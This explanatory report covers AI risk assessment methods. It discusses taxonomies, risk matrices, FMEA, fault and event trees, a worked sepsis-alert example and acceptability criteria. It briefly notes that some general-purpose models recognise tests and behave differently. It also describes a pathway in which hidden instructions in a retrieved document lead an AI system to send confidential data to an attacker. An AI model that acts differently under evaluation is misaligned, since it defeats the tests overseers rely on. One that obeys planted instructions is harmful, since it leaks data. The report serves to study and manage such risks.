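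But a framework may cover a subject even where that comparison has a blank. For example, the comparison shows no match for agents in MIT's taxonomy, although the taxonomy has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. The three also work for Eticas, a firm that sells AI audits and so benefits if companies believe the official frameworks are incomplete. The dates still support their argument.

### Coverage in US federal documents

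In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used MIT's 24 subdomains to examine 684 federal documents on AI up to 20 January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. They measured breadth as the share of documents that mention a type of risk, and depth as the share of those that describe clear measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph.

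| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 44% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
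| Inequality and poorer jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | n/a |

No type of risk reaches a depth of 50%, so most documents that mention a risk spend no more than a few sentences on it. More documents mention security than any other risk, but fewer than a quarter of them describe detailed measures for it. Environmental, economic and multi-agent risks receive the thinnest coverage. The 11% for multi-agent risks represents a single document.

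Hung and colleagues suggest that economic risks receive little attention because people disagree about what would be fair, and multi-agent risks because they are new and technical. Both explanations are plausible, but counting documents can't test either of them.

In a survey, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each type of risk. The gaps between their ratings and the coverage in the 684 documents were largest for finance and health care. Health care appears in 170 of the documents, and 67 of those cover it in detail.

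The collection leaves out most general laws, and health care has many that apply to AI without mentioning it, so hospitals are not necessarily free to use AI as they like. The collection also includes proposals that never became law, and it counts a narrow bill as much as a major executive order. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the documents after researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on just six documents. The figures are reliable enough to distinguish a count of 332 documents from a count of nine, but small differences in depth mean little.

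### How long a list should be

The main argument for long lists is that short ones miss risks. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A company that relies on only one framework may therefore overlook risks that others cover.

A common list also helps people notice when they are using one word for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. A hospital and a vendor could agree to "assess privacy" and then assess different things. Shared categories make studies like the federal mapping possible, too.

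But a long list can make an assessment seem complete when it isn't. At one minute per entry, the sepsis vendor would need almost 29 hours to go through all 1,725 risks, and it would mark most of them "not applicable". The length of the resulting file might impress an auditor even if nobody had asked the laboratory about its plans.

Lists of hazards also go out of date. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. Some of the added risks are duplicates, but a company that copied the list into its procedures in 2024 would now be missing the contents of 31 frameworks added since then. Printed standards have the same problem and change more slowly.

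An entry in a list also doesn't show how large a risk is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for an early version of GPT-4, all of which fall under the heading of personal data leakage. Testers tried to make the model reveal email addresses from earlier in the conversation. It revealed none when they simply asked, but it revealed addresses in 51% of trials after they had shown it one example of a disclosure, and in 84% after three examples.

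A framework can list a risk without including a way to reduce it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents, four of which did not connect their measures to particular risks. NIST's generative AI profile does connect them, and it contributed 203 measures, more than any other document. Its list of twelve risks is therefore more useful to a company that builds generative systems than many longer lists.

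On balance, a list of a few dozen entries is worth the time if the team has first searched for hazards itself. At five minutes per entry, the sepsis vendor could go through MIT's 24 subdomains and the 40 risk sources from the AI Act in a little over five hours. For every entry it rejects, it should write down a reason that someone else could dispute, because a later reader learns nothing from "not applicable". It should also record the version and date of each list.

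Records of past failures are a useful supplement because they don't depend on what experts can imagine. Golpayegani and colleagues describe several public collections, one of which contains more than 2,200 incidents from media reports. A missed alarm on a hospital ward rarely makes the news, so the vendor would learn more by asking hospitals that already use such software what has gone wrong.

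## Estimating likelihood and severity

To find out which hazards matter most, the sepsis vendor's team has to estimate how often each one leads to harm and how bad the harm is. Like the frameworks for organisations, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves the choice of method open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions, which differ widely in how much information they contain.

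### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The team puts each hazard in a cell, and the cell determines the hazard's rating, such as "medium" or "high".

The bands on each axis are often a factor of ten wide. Suppose one cell covers events that happen between 10 and 100 times a year and keep a patient in hospital for one to ten extra days. A hazard that occurs ten times a year and adds one day each time causes 10 extra patient-days, while one that occurs almost 100 times and adds almost ten days each time causes nearly 1,000. Both get the same rating, although the second does nearly a hundred times as much harm.

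A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard that occurs exactly 100 times a year, with one patient-day lost each time, leads to a loss of 100 patient-days a year. It falls in the next likelihood band up, so many matrices would rate it above the one that leads to a loss of nearly 1,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar reversal involving two fuel leaks and a US military standard.

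The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, calculated in 2008 that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. He also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, which the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes is often the case.

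A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance. Suppose a matrix has two bands per axis, divided at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, and each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated "medium" because its likelihood is in the upper band, but its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.035. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low", but its expected harm is 0.14, four times as much. Every "medium" hazard in this example has less expected harm than every "low" one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

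Defenders of matrices usually say that they are quick, that anyone can read them, and that they get a nurse, an engineer and a manager to discuss the same hazards. Talbot, who writes about risk management, agrees with Cox that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, but objects that the only severity table in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper does not properly describe the likelihood levels. Clearer descriptions would help two people put the same hazard in the same cell, but each cell would still cover the same range of likelihoods and severities.

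A team can still rank some hazards reliably using a matrix with tenfold bands. It numbers the bands on each axis from lowest to highest and adds each hazard's two numbers. If one hazard's total is at least two higher than another's, its expected harm must be larger, provided the team has put both in the right cells. If the totals differ by one or are equal, either hazard could have the larger expected harm. A matrix can therefore separate the worst hazards from the trivial ones, but the team needs another method to rank those in between.

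### Multiplying FMEA scores

Teams that use FMEA often score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, compares treating it as twice as bad to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35, and finds the same mistake in a risk matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

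The table shows what can go wrong, using invented scores for two failures of the sepsis system. The last column replaces the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with labels that double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8).

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Product with doubling labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes its codes | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 | 32,768 |
| The screen shows a new alert below older ones | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 | 8,192 |

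The team would fix the screen first with the usual labels, but would deal with the codes first with doubling labels. Both sets keep every score in the same order, so the ranking depends on a choice of numbers that the team probably never discussed.

Multiplication is valid when the numbers represent actual quantities. The vendor could estimate how many times a year each failure happens, what share of those failures staff overlook and how many patients each overlooked failure harms. These estimates may be poor, but multiplying them gives an expected number of patients harmed per year.

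### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Three kinds of diagram help a team break a harmful event into steps that it can estimate separately.

A **fault tree** starts with the event to avoid, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. For the sepsis model, the top event could be "a patient with sepsis gets treatment late". This happens only if no useful alert reaches the nurse and staff do not notice the signs themselves, so analysts join these two causes with an AND gate. The alert can fail because the software does not recognise a code, the model gives the patient a low score, or the alert goes to the wrong ward. Any one of these is enough, so they go under an OR gate.

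If the causes under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. For two independent causes under an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts their product, so that cases where both occur are not counted twice. Analysts also look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here each set pairs an alert failure with staff not noticing, so better checks by staff would help against all of them.

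An **event tree** runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a patient developing sepsis, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a branch to calculate how often that sequence occurs.

A **bow-tie diagram** combines the two. The hazardous event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls that prevent the event, such as a check on incoming codes, go on the left, and controls that limit the damage, such as a nurse's round, go on the right. A bow-tie is easy to explain to a hospital manager, but it only shows where the controls are, not how well they work.

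According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They point out that this method assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is rarely possible for AI systems in open-ended settings.

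### How many patients are treated late

An event tree works quite well for the sepsis model because the model's task is narrow. The model misses 20% of the hospital group's 4,000 sepsis cases a year, or 800. Suppose that one in ten patients whose treatment starts late dies because of the delay.

| | Staff catch 70% of the missed cases | Staff catch 40% of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the model | 800 | 800 |
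| Caught by staff in time | 560 | 320 |
| Treated late | 240 | 480 |
| Deaths from the delay | 24 | 48 |

A vendor could easily underestimate by half how many sepsis cases its model and hospital staff will both miss. Suppose the model misses 20% of 4,000 cases, and staff missed 30% of cases before the hospital bought the software. If the vendor treats the two failures as independent, it multiplies the rates and estimates that both will miss 6% of cases, or 240. But the vendor should use the staff's failure rate among sepsis patients who get no alert. If that rate is 60%, because nurses have come to rely on the alerts, both will miss 12% of cases, or 480.

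Automation bias is only one reason the model and the staff may miss the same patients. Mild or unusual symptoms are harder for both to recognise, so staff may catch fewer than 70% of the model's missed cases even if they stay as alert as before.

The hospital can measure this by taking a random sample of sepsis patients who got no alert and counting how many of them staff identified in time. A sample of 200 would give the rate to within about seven percentage points, enough to distinguish 40% from 70%. Each ten-point difference in the rate corresponds to eight deaths a year.

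The death rate is harder to establish because some patients treated late would have died anyway. If the delay kills one in twenty, the two estimates become 12 and 24 deaths, and if it kills one in five, they become 48 and 96. The vendor should therefore report the range from 12 to 96 and explain which assumptions produce each figure. These figures assume that staff act on every alert, so they exclude any harm from alerts that nurses dismiss.

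Even a correct estimate can look large or small depending on how the vendor expresses it. Twenty-four deaths among 100,000 admissions is about one in 4,200, which sounds rare, but the chance that at least one patient in the hospital group dies this way during the year is practically 100%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes the same gap between the probability of harm per interaction and per year. It warns of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation makes their system look safer, and recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would add one line to the sepsis vendor's report.

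### What a clean test can show

Tests can supply some of these probabilities, but showing that a failure is rare takes many of them. Suppose the vendor tests its check on incoming codes *n* times and the check works every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

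After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Some failures appear only in real patients with sepsis. The hospital group has 4,000 such patients a year, so 30,000 trials would take seven and a half years. For the same reason, aircraft makers, who have to show far lower failure rates, cannot rely on testing alone.

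The upper bound also helps with a problem that Gasiola and colleagues raise. Some analysts would assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred in the data, which rewards a company for collecting as little data as possible. The upper bound is higher when there is less data. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

But the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Thirty thousand tests on slight variations of the same hundred patient records are not independent. Tests with the old laboratory codes no longer reflect the conditions of use once the codes change, however many the vendor runs. Distribution shift is so damaging to risk estimates because the team may have measured the failure rate accurately for conditions that no longer exist. General-purpose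 models add a further difficulty because some can recognise a test and behave differently.

### Identical copies

Engineers often protect a system by adding a second component in case the first fails. If two independent detectors each miss 20% of cases, together they miss 4%, which would reduce the sepsis model's 800 missed cases to 160. But two copies of the same model with the same inputs miss the same patients, so the number stays at 800. Two different models trained on the same records would probably miss somewhat fewer, but there is no reason to expect them to miss as few as 160.

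Copies of an AI model in different hospitals share the same faults, so they can fail together. Suppose 50 hospital groups use the model and each has a one-in-50 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about one group has a failure in a typical year, and the vendor can send its engineers there. If the cause is a fault in an update that goes to everyone, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 50 years all the groups have a failure at once. The average is one group a year in both cases, so an assessment that reports only the average would miss the difference, which would matter a great deal to a vendor with one support team.

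### Extreme harms

Multiplying probability by severity can hide a very rare but very severe harm, because a low enough probability makes almost any harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk. They argue that the EU AI Act implies that assessors should consider severity first and give probability a secondary role. The sepsis vendor would then examine every way a patient could die before dismissing any as too unlikely to matter.

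Risks are hard to score by multiplying probability by severity when the possible harm has no obvious limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity. A system with a one-in-ten chance of causing the catastrophe would get the same score as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a safeguard that made the catastrophe a million times less likely would appear to achieve nothing. Assessors of such risks have to compare the probabilities directly or give the harm a finite value that others can dispute.

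### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines hazard identification, trees and estimates of uncertainty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI, which has little failure history to learn from.

Their assessors do not begin with a list of familiar threats. They work through a taxonomy of "aspects" of the system and its surroundings, in four categories:

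- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows that could enable harm, such as how to find security weaknesses.
- **Affordances:** what it has access to, such as the internet or a company's files.
- **Impact domains:** who or what could suffer, from individuals to the natural environment.

For each aspect, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from what the system does well and from its mistakes. In more thorough assessments, they also look at pairs of aspects because, for example, knowledge of security weaknesses is more dangerous in a system with internet access.

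The assessors then write out a "risk pathway" from the aspect to the harm. In one example, an attacker slips a document with hidden instructions into the files that an AI system searches. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can build a pathway forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

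Assessors estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. For a simple misuse pathway, they might multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. They then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. Severity has six levels, up to global catastrophe. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid suggesting a precision that nobody has.

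A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, so the method has the weaknesses of any risk matrix. On a scale with a band from 10 to 100 deaths, for instance, the sepsis vendor's estimates of 24 and 48 would fall in the same band, which would hide the effect of automation bias. Losing that detail is acceptable when a risk estimate could be a thousand times too high or too low, but not when a product's makers can measure the difference.

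The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole, and sorts the risks into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate log records the assumptions and evidence. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, and the report card uses the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimation, but a large team may rate a system as riskier than a small team would, because the highest of ten estimates will usually be above the highest of three. A system with twenty serious risks can also get the same rating as a system with one.

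There is little evidence yet on how well the method works. Wisakanto and colleagues report that risk assessment experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The accompanying workbook was an alpha version in "initial user testing". The researchers do not report whether two teams assessing the same system reach similar results, which would be the most useful thing to test next. They also acknowledge that people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, so the lowest likelihood bands are unlikely to mean much.

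### Models of AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates losses in dollars. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

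Murray and colleagues first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, nine experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them in a workshop, and estimated again. The model required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers had approached 43 experts to find those nine.

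For the other eight risk models, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. Running each risk model many times with values drawn from the estimates then gave a range of possible losses.

The AI systems of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models and reduced them in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the reductions arose partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

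In the ransomware model for small companies, human experts and experts simulated by a language model gave similar probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, two factors that are each 70% lower make the total about eleven times smaller. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other about quantities, and one gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it.

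Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Another reason for caution is that attackers have much better models in December 2026 than they had in October 2025. The results for AI that can solve every task in the two tests, which show higher losses, are probably more relevant now.

Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with one that some of them developed to estimate whether a risk crosses a set threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, and can include defences as well as attacks. But a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other, and the number of probabilities it needs grows fast as variables depend on more of the others. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities.

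Other researchers ask experts directly for the final probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, they gave an average estimate of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types. The highest average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

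That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, so it would shrink if more experts took part, even if none of them knew anything new. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

Readers also cannot combine the 24 estimates into one overall probability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the risks referred to the same few events, the combined chance could be close to the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The survey does not show where between these two figures the experts would put the combined chance.

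### Whether the numbers help

The case for numbers is strongest where people would otherwise argue about what words mean. Two experts can agree that AI gives attackers "meaningful" help while one has a 5% increase in mind and the other a tenfold one. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find the exact step on which they disagree. A model can also show which step limits an attack, and so where a defence would help most. Even rough figures may be enough for that because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, two models can give very different totals and still rank the same one of three safeguards as best.

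A calculated figure can look more reliable than its inputs. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that detailed models give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Most current models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling those links is laborious, because ten factors form 45 pairs. Nobody can check the estimates against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened. These criticisms deserve particular attention because Murray and Wisakanto are among Jackson's co-authors.

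Defenders of numerical estimates reply that refusing to estimate does not remove the uncertainty. A manager who approves a release "on balance" has also made a judgement about probability, but nobody else can examine it. This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but it does not justify using them for every purpose. Most misuse models cover only a few scenarios, so they tend to leave out part of the risk. They can help a company choose between two safeguards, but a low total from such a model is weak evidence that its system is safe enough to release.

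The sepsis vendor is in a much better position because it can measure two of the three inputs to its event tree, the model's miss rate and the staff's, in the hospitals that use the product. If it reports 24 deaths a year without having checked how often staff catch the cases the model misses, it has failed to collect data that was available to it.

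## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Suppose the vendor has checked and found that staff catch only 40% of the cases the model misses. The estimate is then 48 deaths a year from late treatment. Before the hospital group bought the model, staff treated 30% of the 4,000 sepsis patients late, and 120 died because of the delay.

The vendor compares this estimate with the risk criteria it fixed beforehand. If the risk meets them, the vendor accepts it. If not, the vendor either reduces the risk and evaluates it again or stops, which can mean withdrawing the product or limiting where customers may use it. Fixing the criteria first matters here because 48 deaths can look good or terrible depending on whether the vendor compares them with 120.

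### Fixed limits

The simplest criterion is a number that the risk may not exceed. The best-known example is in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill several people must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers, the limit is one in 10 million.

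The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. It does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It applies such probabilities only to hazards that statistics can describe. For design errors in complex systems, which nobody can test in every state, it accepts evidence of disciplined development, including checks that the design meets each requirement. Neither approach suits a learning system well, because tests cannot show such a low failure rate and the system's parameters do not follow written requirements.

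ONR, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets two levels for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a person outside it. The risk should be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and below 1 in a million, inspectors need not ask for improvements. In ONR's own text, these figures apply to an individual, per year, and cover all the facilities on the site together, whereas Ziosi and colleagues give them per plant-year. Building a second reactor therefore doesn't raise the limit. The individual is the hypothetical person at most risk, so a low average risk among the neighbours is not enough to meet it. A separate limit of 1 in 100,000 a year covers accidents that would kill 100 people or more.

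Applying the nuclear limit to a hospital would give an absurd result. If each admission is a different person, 48 deaths among 100,000 admissions is about 1 in 2,100, almost five times the upper limit. The hospital would have to give up the model and go back to a higher death rate of 1 in 830. The nuclear limit is meant for dangers the plant creates, whereas the software did not cause the patients' sepsis.

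A more sensible limit for the vendor might be that late treatment kills no more than 2% of sepsis patients. The hospital group's figure of 1.2% is within that limit, but it assumes that the delay kills one in ten patients treated late. If the delay kills one in five, the figure is 2.4%, which is over the limit. For close cases, ONR tells inspectors to take a pessimistic view and not to let operators meet a target by refining the calculation.

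### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they already meet the limit. Regulators usually call this reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator has to take a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the higher the risk, the stronger the operator's case for refusing it has to be. The duty still applies when the risk is below 1 in a million, although inspectors stop pressing for further reductions at that level.

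Suppose the vendor values preventing a death at €2 million, and a second alert channel would cost €5 million and prevent two deaths. The channel would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because its cost exceeds the €4 million benefit. ALARP would probably still require it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. If the channel cost €100 million, the vendor could refuse to add it.

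This criterion is useful for the sepsis model because the vendor can't justify the remaining risk just by pointing to the improvement from 120 deaths to 48. A check on incoming laboratory codes costs little, so the vendor would have trouble justifying its absence at any number of deaths. The weakness is that ALARP is applied only to measures somebody has proposed, and a vendor that has never heard about the code changes won't consider a code check.

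### No worse than the existing system

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The sepsis model passes, with 48 deaths compared with 120. It would also pass if the delay killed one in five patients, with 96 deaths compared with 240. The vendor therefore doesn't need to settle the death rate, the figure it knows least about.

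The comparison depends on a baseline that can change. Suppose nurses have come to rely on the alerts so much that, if the hospital switched the software off, they would catch only 40% of all cases in time and 240 patients a year would die. A replacement model with 150 deaths a year would then look like a large improvement, although the hospital had only 120 before it bought any software. Ziosi and colleagues see the same danger in "marginal risk", a similar comparison that developers of general-purpose models use. The vendor can guard against it by keeping the original figure of 120 and comparing every later version with that.

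Judging risk "overall" resembles a principle described in IEC 31010, "globally at least equivalent", which can accept more risk in one place if the reduction elsewhere is at least as large. The model would pass if it caused eight extra deaths at one hospital and prevented 80 at the others.

### Comparing costs and benefits

A cost-benefit comparison converts all costs and benefits into one unit, usually money. Suppose the group has ten hospitals that each pay €200,000 a year, and the 1,600 hours nurses spend on false alerts cost €40 an hour. The group then spends about €2.06 million to prevent 72 deaths, or roughly €29,000 per death, far below the vendor's value of €2 million per death.

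Cost-benefit analysis is the only one of the four criteria that helps a hospital decide whether its money would save more lives if spent on nurses. But Ziosi and colleagues consider it a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because some harms have no obvious price. ONR accepts it as part of an ALARP argument but not as the whole argument, and does not let operators use it to justify falling short of established good practice.

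### A hospital that gains nothing

So far the model looks acceptable by most criteria. But suppose it catches only half of the 400 sepsis cases one hospital sees each year.

| | Sepsis cases | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 400 | 12 (3%) | 12 (3%) |
| The other nine | 3,600 | 108 (3%) | 36 (1%) |
| Whole group | 4,000 | 120 (3%) | 48 (1.2%) |

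The criteria now give different answers depending on whether the vendor applies them to the group or to the hospital:

| Criterion | Whole group | The one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2% | Passes at 1.2% | Fails at 3% |
| ALARP | Passes only if no reasonable measure remains | Fails if the vendor could adapt the model to this hospital at reasonable cost |
| GAMAB | Passes, 48 against 120 | Just passes, 12 against 12 |
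| Cost-benefit | About €29,000 per death prevented | At least €200,000 a year and no fall in deaths |

This hospital has only a tenth of the cases, so its result barely shows in the average. It has 12 deaths with or without the model, but probably not of the same 12 people. Without the model, staff would have treated 30% of its patients late. The model catches 200 patients, of whom 60 would otherwise have been treated late, and this saves six lives. Among the 200 it misses, staff now treat 120 late instead of 60, and six more people die. Across the whole group, the model saves 96 lives and causes 24 additional deaths, which gives the net 72 lives saved in the cost-benefit comparison. None of the four criteria requires the vendor to report the 24 additional deaths.

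The vendor could accept the risk at nine of the ten hospitals and exclude the tenth from the intended purpose until an adapted model meets the 2% limit there. To do that, it has to measure results at each hospital. Deaths are a poor measure at that scale, because a hospital that averages 12 a year could easily have 7 or 17 by chance. The share of cases the model misses is much more reliable. Here it is 50% at one hospital and 17% at the others, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

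An average over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a change of codes silences every alert in the group for a week, and staff still catch only 40% of cases. About five patients die that week instead of one, whereas two would have died without any model. The total for the year rises only from 48 to 52. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision, warns inspectors that an operator should not justify a period of heightened risk solely by averaging it over a longer one.

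### Risks to fundamental rights

Deaths can be counted, but Article 9 of the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and scholars disagree about whether a risk to a right can have a magnitude.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that interferences with fundamental rights can be ranked by severity. Courts already judge how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and in one case an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring someone's personal data. Each time a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks one interest above the other, and enough such rulings would reveal a rough scale. Gasiola and colleagues do not propose a price for every right, and the Commission itself concluded, when it assessed the planned Act, that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights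 in money.

On their reading, the Act then weighs the possible harm against the system's purpose, and the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. Their best evidence is the ban on systems that infer emotions at work, which exempts uses for medical and safety reasons. The interference is just as great in the exempt cases, so the purpose must explain the exemption.

The opposing view, which they attribute to the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, is that rights are moral boundaries on what companies and public bodies may do, and that no benefit is large enough to justify crossing them. If a model discriminates against patients of one ethnic origin, the lives it saves among other patients do not make up for that.

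Gasiola and colleagues accept part of this. They hold that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. But they also allow a system to move from "prohibited" to "high-risk" if the probability of harm is very low, which a strict defender of boundaries would probably reject.

Part of the dispute disappears if ranking harms is kept separate from trading them off against each other. A vendor with two problems has to know which to fix first. It can decide that refusing someone treatment is worse than opening the wrong patient's record without claiming that a thousand opened records are as bad as one refusal, which ordinal grades could not support because they only rank severity.

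The harder disagreement is over benefits. Suppose most patients at the tenth hospital belong to one ethnic minority. Someone who balances rights against purposes could defend releasing the model everywhere while the vendor works on a repair, because it saves a net 72 lives. Someone who treats equality as a boundary would object, but withholding the model from all ten hospitals would save nobody at the tenth. Leaving out only the tenth would spare its patients the harm from misplaced reliance, but they would still die at three times the rate of patients elsewhere. On either view, the vendor should repair the model for that hospital before improving anything else.

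The draft standard prEN 18228 requires criteria for acceptable risk but does not set acceptable levels. It has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC marks the annex as informative, so it will give providers guidance without adding requirements.

### Adding up the residual risks

A vendor can make almost any total risk look acceptable by dividing it among enough hazards. If the vendor allows ten deaths a year for each hazard and attributes the 48 deaths to six hazards with eight deaths each, every hazard passes. Article 9's requirement on overall residual risk guards against this, and prEN 18228 has a separate process for setting the criteria for the total.

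The aviation limit began as a solution to this problem. According to the historical appendix to the FAA guidance, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a total limit for system failures of one per 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the total equally among them, which limited each kind to one per billion flight-hours.

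The limit for each kind of failure is therefore only as reliable as the guess that there are 100 kinds. If there were 1,000, each just within its limit, system failures alone would cause one severe accident per million flight-hours, which is the rate for all causes that the calculation started from. Engineers can at least debate the number for an airliner, but nobody knows how many ways a large AI model could cause serious harm.

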